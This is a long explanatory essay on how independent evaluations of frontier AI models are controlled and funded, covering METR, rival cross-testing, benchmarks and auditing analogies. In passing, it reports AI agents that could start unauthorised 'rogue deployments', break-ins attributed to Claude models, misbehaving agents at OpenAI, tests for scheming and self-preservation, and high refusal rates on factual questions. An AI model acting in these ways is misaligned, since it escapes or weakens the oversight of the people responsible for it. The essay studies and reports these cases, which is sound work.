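Developers usually choose who tests them. A developer can hire biologists to test a model whose real weakness is hacking, or quietly drop a firm after a harsh report. It can also refuse a tester, as Anthropic did in September 2026 when it declined to submit its latest model to Britain's government testing institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Anthropic may have had little choice, because the Trump administration had blocked American developers from giving the institute early access and lifted the block only on 11 October, as CNA reported.

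The developer also decides how much of the model the evaluator can use. OpenAI gave the group that later became METR early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, which solved problems better and could work with longer texts. The group also couldn't fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on examples chosen to bring out a dangerous skill. Restrictions like these bias results toward making a model look safe. Testers who get a model to do something dangerous have shown that it can, but if they fail, either the model is harmless or they may have had too little to work with. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outside evaluators often get limited access and information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

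Someone also has to write the tests and keep them secret. A developer that writes its own tests will tend to look for dangers it has already worked on. If an outsider writes them but sends the questions to the developer's servers, the developer could save the questions and train its next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both evaluators and developers need privacy, and that current methods protect evaluators' secrets poorly. Some evaluators therefore ask developers to promise not to log their questions. For GPT-5, OpenAI let outside groups use their own methods, including METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete and a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

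The last decision is who approves the text. A developer with editorial control could remove a finding, delay it until after a product launch or ask for milder wording. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers typically grant access to non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. These contracts leave developers with substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work.

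A developer that gives up control over access, tests or publication can achieve much the same result through one of the others. For example, an evaluator that is free to publish anything but has seen only one week of records can't report what happened in the other weeks.

### Rivals testing each other

A competitor has the engineers to test a frontier model, and it doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and each published its findings on its own blog on 27 August. Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

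Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery of the user, attempts at self-preservation, help with misuse and abilities that could undermine oversight. It found the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but was concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially on misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models were good at prioritizing a developer's instructions over a user's but weaker at resisting jailbreaks. On scheming, meaning covert pursuit of a model's own goals, they did especially well in some groups of tests and especially badly in others.

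The results on factual questions depend heavily on who writes the test. Claude models often declined to answer when unsure, in up to 70 per cent of cases on some of OpenAI's questions. This meant they made few false statements but were less useful. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and got more of them wrong. A tester who counts only false statements will prefer Claude, while one who counts correct answers may prefer OpenAI's models. Because each company brought its own tests, readers could see how both preferences affected the results.

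Testing each other's models can also make companies gentler. A company that publishes a harsh report on its rival can expect one in return, so both may benefit from restraint. Anthropic did admit that some of OpenAI's models were as well aligned as its own, so the exercise was more than advertising. But nobody outside the two companies could tell what either chose to leave out.

Access was the weakest part, because each company tested models that any customer could use, and both had released newer ones by the time the results came out. The arrangement was also fragile, since Anthropic had cut OpenAI off from its tools earlier that August over a suspected breach of its terms of use, as Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reported.

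A legally binding agreement would make it harder for a company to cut off a rival's access during a dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating one in September 2026, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026). Each would test the other's commercial models through the ordinary customer interface and keep none of the other's data. The ban on keeping data should reassure a company that fears its rival will train on its model's answers. Depending on the wording, it could also leave the tester without the transcripts it needs to defend a disputed finding.

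The agreement would not have caught the July breach at Hugging Face, because a rival with a customer account would not have seen OpenAI's internal test environment or its logs. Rivals can contribute tests and have a motive to find faults, but only an evaluator with no competing product can safely see such records.

### Benchmarks with many competitors

A benchmark, a standard test run on many models, avoids some of the problems of bilateral deals because one host applies the same test to everyone. The host also controls the questions, the entry rules and the published ranking.

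MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of technology companies and universities, began by testing how fast computers run AI. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, which measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers to prompts in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons. The paper *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. A working group of people from companies, universities and civil society agreed on what counts as unsafe. MLCommons has about 24,000 prompts, and a set of AI models judges the answers. Half the prompts are for practice and half are hidden for the official grading, so a developer would gain little by memorising the practice prompts. This protection is incomplete for closed models, because the hidden prompts must pass through the developer's servers.

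Models get one of five grades. The top grade requires fewer than one unsafe answer in a thousand, and the others depend on how a model compares with a reference built from two openly available models. In the first round, no model got the top grade. Claude and small models from Google and Microsoft got the next grade, "very good", while GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama got "good". "Good" means roughly as safe as the reference models, though a customer could easily mistake it for an absolute judgment.

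Members of MLCommons made several of the graded models, and its president, Peter Mattson, was a Google engineer. However, no single company could set the test to suit itself, and the first results didn't simply favour the largest members. A bigger problem is that the working group might leave out a danger that every member would rather not measure, without anyone objecting. The first AILuminate benchmark tested answers to single prompts, so a model could do well on it and still break out of a test environment when acting as an agent.

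Members of the public write the prompts on Chatbot Arena, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a ranking with a rating system like the one used in chess. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023, and a company, LMArena, took it over in 2025. Developers cannot choose the questions or the judges, so the ranking looked hard to manipulate.

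Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that LMArena's rules gave large developers an advantage. They analysed about two million comparisons of 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. LMArena let some developers test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The study also estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the site's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. In an experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

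Private testing can raise a developer's published score even if all the versions it tests are equally good. Suppose each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of σ. On average, the highest of 10 scores will exceed the true score by about 1.5σ, and the highest of 27 will exceed it by about 2σ. If σ is 10 points, a developer that tests 27 versions and publishes the best result gains about 20 points on average, while a small developer that tests only one gains nothing.

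LMArena replied that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. It said open models made up about two-fifths of the comparisons, and objected that the large training gain came from a different test. It also defended not publishing scores for models the public couldn't use. The reply is partly convincing because new votes after a release gradually correct a lucky score, but this works only if the developer releases the model it tested. Meta took second place with an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, but the version it released ranked around 32nd. LMArena then said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as intended, and it tightened the rules.

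Several of the study's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies the rules favoured. But others came from universities, and LMArena's change of policy supports part of the study's case. A rule about how many versions a company could try before publishing one was enough for LMArena to affect the ranking, without any hidden control over the votes.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

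Testing how a company uses its own models requires much deeper access than a benchmark does. In February 2026, METR began a pilot of this kind of testing with four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it published the results in May. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust. It expected this robustness to increase substantially within months.

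Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, how they used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

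METR assessed companies during a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March, whether or not they were releasing anything. Tests that accompany a product launch can miss a powerful model that a company uses only internally. A fixed period also makes it harder for developers to choose a convenient time to be tested, although they still choose whether to take part.

METR acknowledged that these terms were "not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies took part, but readers could not have known if a fifth had read its private report and withdrawn. The option to withdraw also gave the four some bargaining power, because METR would have lost part of its study if one of them had left.

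The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public facts about themselves. METR disclosed such a redaction only if it considered the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers who want to judge the evidence for themselves have less of it than METR had.

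METR's dependence on good relations with the companies also affected the text. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question, as any careful author might. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which is a greater loss to readers. One advantage of examining four rivals in the same month is that outsiders can learn which has the weakest safeguards. METR gave up much of that advantage, probably because companies would be less willing to join a study that might rank them last.

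Even so, the terms were far better than those of METR's early work. In an earlier statement, METR said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and called those engagements informal pilots or research collaborations. Non-disclosure agreements gave METR no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected those findings to affect a release. In 2026, METR could publish a report on four companies, and none of them could veto it.

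METR had also shown that it would criticise a company it worked with. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report which argued that there was a very low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research, and found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published one review of the original and another that covered the expected changes, and told readers to rely on the first so that a later correction would not hide the earlier mistake. METR still agreed, on other evidence, that the risk was very low. It remains untested whether METR and a developer could keep working together after an open disagreement about a dangerous model.

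### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to concede editorial control. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI called for "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. One of these people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had evolved by 8 October.

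Anthropic told Reuters this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

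These replies do not rule out considerable company control. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If a company considers its training methods a trade secret, it can weaken an evaluator's main finding about those methods, without disputing it, by refusing to let the evaluator publish the supporting details.

The companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to their competitors. Evaluators can also lose secrets by accident. METR's *Updates* disclose that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the precautions under discussion would affect the evaluation. If a company employee watches the evaluators at work, an engineer may be less willing to tell them about a problem. If evaluators can't work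 at two developers at the same time, the same team will find it harder to compare them.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. It adds that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was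 removed.

Anthropic is developing two lower tiers of access for other evaluators. The basic tier is for narrow investigations, and evaluators in it need Anthropic's approval to publish. The middle tier offers more information and publication rights similar to METR's. SecureBio is in the basic tier for its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A new evaluator may well misunderstand an unfamiliar system, and a right to comment would let Anthropic correct factual errors without controlling publication. Anthropic also said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review, so SecureBio has a reason to please the company when it most needs to show its independence.

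The August investigation at OpenAI shows how access and editing can interact. According to The Decoder, METR had said in July that outsiders investigating misbehaving agents would need, among other things, the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or test environments, and interviews with staff. A full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

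METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens by stating that OpenAI made no undisclosed redactions important to the conclusions. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI. They praised the access they eventually received and stood by their findings. They also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their drafting. No contract can remove that pressure as long as the developer can choose not to invite anyone next time.

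The focus on a single week became a political issue. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period, whether it had refused any request, and whether the evaluators had seen the logs for the whole operation.

| METR's work | What METR could examine | Who controlled publication | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude | For GPT-4, early versions without fine-tuning | METR had no right to disclose its findings | METR |
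| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | METR, but companies approved the release of non-public facts | METR |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Agent transcripts, mostly from one week | METR and Redwood, with redactions by OpenAI | Reuters |
| Work inside Anthropic, since October 2026 | Most systems open to Anthropic's risk assessors | METR, subject to narrow redactions it can question publicly | Reuters |

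Anthropic also promised not to veto findings about incidents, so METR should be free to publish what it learns about the break-ins by Claude models. In the following three weeks, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's list of updates up to 5 November includes no investigation of the break-ins, but it also omits some of METR's other work, including its report on OpenAI.

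A columnist in Financial Express proposed that an independent reviewer with security expertise, rather than the company or the evaluator, decide disputed redactions. The published version would record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and any material disagreement. Both sides would have to trust another person with the secrets, which could cause delay. Recording the disagreement would be much easier than bringing in a reviewer, and it would stop a company from removing an objection along with the evidence for it.

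### Proposed safeguards

An outside evaluation of a model can mean anything from an afternoon with a chatbot to months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much an audit can establish. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier models. Level 2, its near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of risks across the whole company.

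At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything that mattered. Neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet. METR's Frontier Risk Report seems to fall between levels 1 and 2, because METR looked at how whole companies used AI but relied heavily on information those companies supplied.

Deep access doesn't make an auditor independent, so Brundage and colleagues add separate safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period before moving to or from a developer. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and boards and sometimes regulators would receive the unredacted report. An audit would lapse when its assumptions no longer held, for example after a company changed its model. The paper's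 many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organizations that would probably get more work if developers followed the paper's advice. Those staff also know from experience where existing contracts fail.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has turned similar ideas into a standard called AEF-1. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, sets out conditions for evaluators who work inside a developer:

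- They have full editorial control. Developers don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
- Each developer uses several evaluators, who may say where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Redactions are time-limited and protect only specified interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
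- Developers can't punish an unflattering report with a lawsuit, and evaluators have funding that would survive one.
- Evaluators get the same access as the developer's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

METR's terms at Anthropic come close to meeting these conditions, but SecureBio's don't, because Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes. Faculty, Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator, raises a different problem. Its owner, the consultancy Accenture, announced in December 2025 that it would train about 30,000 employees to use Claude, which looks like other significant business with Anthropic. Anthropic is also talking to Hugging Face. NVIDIA, which develops its own models, has agreed to buy Hugging Face.

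Nobody enforces the conditions, and the Forum uses its letter to ask others to standardise and codify them. The letter also cites METR's Frontier Risk Report as an early use of AEF-1, although the companies in that pilot could leave silently. Readers therefore still need to check the terms of an evaluation that follows AEF-1.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's members may be less independent than their letter suggests. He points to people who move between these organisations and the industry. Page Hedley, who heads Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman also argues that many of the groups grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI.

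These connections don't show that anyone softened a finding, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's evidence is a reason to doubt that METR routinely does. But the letter's ban on ownership, other business and conditional payment would not exclude a developer's former employees, or prevent all of its evaluators from having the same donors. Hiring several evaluators is supposed to bring in different views, but this works less well if they depend on the same few people for money and jobs. METR relies on donations and also receives access and computing credits from the companies it evaluates.

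## Who pays the host

METR turns down developers' money but accepts their computing credits. Most hosts and evaluators make a similar compromise because testing frontier models is expensive and the companies that build them are the obvious funders. How much this matters depends largely on what a funder can do if it dislikes the findings.

### How money reaches a host

Industry associations usually charge dues, and members may get votes in return. A member can stop paying, but often only at the end of a fixed term. An evaluator can instead charge the company it examines. This is the simplest arrangement and probably the riskiest, because a disappointed client can hire someone else next time. If several companies pay into a pool and a separate manager hands out the money, no evaluator depends on one company for its contract, but the manager becomes powerful.

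Foundations and wealthy donors often have no product to protect, but they have opinions about which dangers matter, and a host that hopes for a second grant will pay attention to those opinions. Public grants depend on budgets and elections. Developers can also give help in kind, such as free use of models, computers or staff. Outsiders may find it hard to value this help, and a developer can withdraw it quickly.

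### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that payment changes what auditors report comes from factory audits in India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, which was supposed to measure the plant's pollution in three seasons and report to the state's pollution board. The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence.

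Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 under a new system and left 240 under the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting plants choose, and a central pool paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. Auditors whose readings best matched the engineers'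 earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of those plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

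False reports of this kind were about 80 per cent less common under the new system, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the pool paid them, so the fall can't be due to better auditors choosing the new system.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the others about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters. The pollution board often threatened to close plants that exceeded the limit many times over, or ordered their power cut off, but it rarely did either for small violations. Honest audits apparently changed behaviour where a regulator was likely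 to act on them, so AI evaluations may have less effect if nobody with such powers receives the reports.

The researchers tested all these changes together, so the central pool's separate effect is unknown. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but this comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, since an auditor could take the money and report as before. Paying from a pool would also do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. The researchers raised the pool's money, so the experiment did not test a pool financed by the plants.

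Applying the design to AI would be difficult. No instrument can check a judgment that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer the way a second engineer can measure the same chimney, though another team could rerun the tests. Random assignment would also be harder, because there are few evaluators and they need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to learn a client's affairs. They also expect reputation to count for more where there are few auditors, which may make AI evaluators more careful than the cheap audit firms of Gujarat. But they point out that American finance had a similarly concentrated market and still got unreliable reports.

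### Company-funded drug studies

A sponsor can also influence research that is competently done. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded by others. The manufacturer-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

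The usual checks on a study's methods did not explain this. Company-funded studies assigned patients randomly and followed them up about as well as other studies did, and they were better at blinding (hiding from patients and researchers who gets which treatment). However, their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor could influence a study, including framing the question and choosing which results to publish. An AI developer could do the same by paying for a careful test of a danger its model doesn't pose.

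This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned sponsors at random. Companies may pay mainly for trials of products they already expect to work, which would produce some of the same pattern without any bias. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The estimate for reported harms was too uncertain to be useful. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, nevertheless called it "definitive evidence" of bias, a stronger claim than those ratings support.

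### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

AI research has had its own dispute about a sponsor. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the 300 core problems it commissioned. It also has the problems and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch holds back. Epoch is free to test any company's models and publish the results.

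Until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024, Epoch's contract prevented it from revealing that OpenAI had funded the FrontierMath benchmark and could see most of the problems. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then drew attention to the arrangement and led to a discussion of how people had misunderstood the benchmark. The news site Ars Technica, for example, had written that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them.

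Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the organisation had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who contributed problems. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch had mentioned a held-back set as a further safeguard, but on another forum, Bruce pointed out in *Bruce's Shortform* that this set did not yet exist.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a developer can benefit from access to them without training on them, for instance by using them to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI's funding therefore gave it an advantage over the other companies on the benchmark, even though Epoch remained free to publish whatever scores it found.

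In response, Epoch published the ownership and access terms and promised to be more open in future collaborations. In April 2026, Our World in Data (2026), a site that charts research data, stated beside its FrontierMath scores that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's models were among those tested. Readers can now discount those models' scores, but they can't work out how much to discount them.

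### What evaluators accept

METR accepts no money from AI companies. It relies on foundations, individual donors and Britain's AI Security Institute, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

METR has also become stricter about gifts from developers' staff. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to such gifts if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. As of December 2026, METR accepts no donations made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction, according to its *Why donate?* page. This probably excludes some of the people most willing to give. Barnes had said that fundraising limited hiring, because METR competes for researchers with the companies it examines, where pay has risen steeply.

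The free credits are harder to give up. The theft of a METR access key in 2026 gives some idea of their worth. METR (2026) estimated that the thief used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks, all of which a developer had given METR for free. METR did not notice at the time, partly because its own tests regularly use huge amounts of credits.

Barnes listed free access to models among METR's conflicting incentives. Credits compromise an evaluator less than cash would, since METR can't pay salaries with them and any developer that wants a test has to provide access to its model anyway. But METR also uses free access for its general research. If a developer withdrew it after a harsh report, METR would have to find a lot of money or do less work. Another developer's credits would help little, because METR could generally use them only for that developer's own models.

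Apollo Research, which tests OpenAI's models for signs of scheming, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) asks clients to pay a fair market price. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluations. Fees could let evaluators grow without waiting for donors to take an interest. However, a fixed fee doesn't stop an evaluator from wanting repeat business, which gave auditors in Gujarat a reason to be lenient.

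### The AI Safety Fund

Apollo also refuses miscellaneous grants from organisations whose models it tests. It published this rule on 26 November 2025, and two weeks later the Frontier Model Forum announced that Apollo would receive a grant from the AI Safety Fund, to which OpenAI had contributed. The grant does not necessarily break the rule, because the Fund also contains philanthropic money. But it is unclear whether pooling money in this way makes an evaluator independent of the companies that contribute.

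The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with just over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the donors as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. It does not give each donor's share.

The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, initially administered the AI Safety Fund. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* called Meridian an independent administrator, though Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) said Meridian would work with the Forum and draw on member companies' expertise. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum has run the Fund directly since.

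The calls for proposals for the latest round went out under Meridian in late 2024, and the Frontier Model Forum announced the results a year later. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 winners, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who share over $5 million. Besides Apollo, they include SecureBio, which is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, and Faculty, Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator. The Forum calls the selection rigorous but does not name the people who made it.

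In Gujarat, the plants had no say over the pool that paid their auditors. But the Forum, which manages the AI Safety Fund, answers to a board of member companies' representatives, and those members include all four corporate donors. A researcher whose work embarrassed one of these donors would have to seek the next grant from an organisation that the same company helps run. The Forum may choose grantees purely on merit, but outsiders can't check whether it does. It could ease much of this worry by naming outside reviewers and publishing their conflicts of interest.

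### Dues and votes

Members' fees fund the Forum, and each member must commit to at least three years of financial support, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*. This gives the staff some protection, because a company that dislikes a piece of work can't immediately stop paying. But if the same term applied to the four founders from the Forum's start in July 2023, their minimum commitment ended in July 2026.

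The Linux Foundation's projects often sell membership in tiers. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the Model Context Protocol, charges existing Linux Foundation members $350,000 for Platinum membership and $200,000 for Gold. Silver costs between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on how many people the company employs. Approved universities, non-profits and government bodies can join for free, but they get no vote.

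A higher fee can also buy more votes. At the Yocto Project, a Linux Foundation project for building custom versions of Linux, each Platinum member appoints a board representative with two votes, and each Gold member appoints one with a single vote. The Silver members together elect one representative, who also has one vote. Ombredanne's *What are the membership levels in the Linux Foundation?* explains that Platinum members of the foundation itself pay at least $500,000 a year and each have a seat on its board.

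These rules suit shared software, where the companies that pay most are often the ones that use it most. They suit a safety forum less well, because the victim of an AI break-in may be a small company or a university, which would have little or no say in how the forum handled the case.

The Agentic AI Foundation's Platinum membership structure is worth copying. The foundation allows no more than eight Platinum members, and they all pay about the same. Eight members would bring in at least $2.8 million a year, and losing any one of them would cost the foundation only about an eighth of that.

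### How long a host can survive without a payer

Suppose a host spends $10 million a year, all of it from members, and has $3 million in reserve. If a member that pays $2 million a year leaves and the host doesn't cut spending, the reserve will cover the loss for 18 months. If a founder that pays $6 million a year leaves, the reserve will last only six months.

| Who stops paying | Income lost per year | How long the reserve lasts |
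|---|---|---|
| One of eight equal members | $1.25m | 29 months |
| A member paying $2m | $2m | 18 months |
| One of three equal founders | $3.33m | 11 months |
| A founder paying $6m | $6m | 6 months |
| The only funder | $10m | Under 4 months |

If a founder leaves, a host with eighteen months of funding has time to recruit another member or shrink its staff gradually, but six months may not be long enough to finish investigating that founder. The founder would not need to threaten anyone, because employees can see this themselves and may decide that a difficult case isn't worth their jobs.

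The host would need $9 million in reserve to keep running on savings alone for 18 months after the founder resigns. With a one-year notice period, it would need only the $3 million it already has, because the founder would keep paying for the first 12 months and the reserve would cover the other six.

Equal dues and notice periods work best when only one company is unhappy with the host. If the host proposed a testing rule that every developer disliked, the developers could all give notice in the same week. The host therefore needs some income from outside the industry, even if it covers only a small staff and the archive.

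### The CVE programme's near-lapse

Governments are an obvious source of funding, but a host can depend too heavily on them too. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the programme under a contract with the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

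On Tuesday 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract with CISA to run the CVE list of security flaws would expire the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that the existing list would stay online but that MITRE would add no new flaws after 16 April. MITRE expected the lapse to harm national databases, security products and the teams that respond to attacks. CISA extended the contract late on 15 April, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025) put the contract's value at $57.8 million and the extension at 11 months, to 16 March 2026.

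CISA later denied that money had been the problem and blamed "a contract administration issue", which it said it had resolved before the contract lapsed. If so, the case is an even stronger warning, because the programme came within hours of losing its funding even though officials considered it a priority and nobody had decided to end it. The danger differs from the one in Gujarat, since the government was not trying to influence what MITRE published.

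CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* noted that rival organisations were already forming to replace CVE. A second catalogue would be useful if CVE closed, but if both stayed open, the same flaw might get two numbers, which is the confusion CVE was created to prevent.

In March 2026, shortly before the extension ran out, Brumfield reported in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract to remove the approaching expiry date. Unnamed sources said the programme seemed to have moved from optional spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. That should make another sudden lapse less likely. But the programme still depends on one government, and a later Congress or administration could change the budget again. An AI incident centre with a single public sponsor would have the same weakness, and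 probably fewer users to protest on its behalf.

### Should industry pay most of the cost?

Demis Hassabis wants industry to pay most of the cost of his proposed standards body. SiliconANGLE reported that he also wants industry to supply most of the body's computing infrastructure and technical staff.

He is probably right about the cost. The thief who stole METR's key used credits at a rate of about $10 million a year, roughly as much as the AI Safety Fund raised in total. Few charities could pay such bills for long, and the US government's testing centre already has a reputation for being short of money. It is also fair for companies that profit from powerful models, rather than taxpayers, to pay to have them checked.

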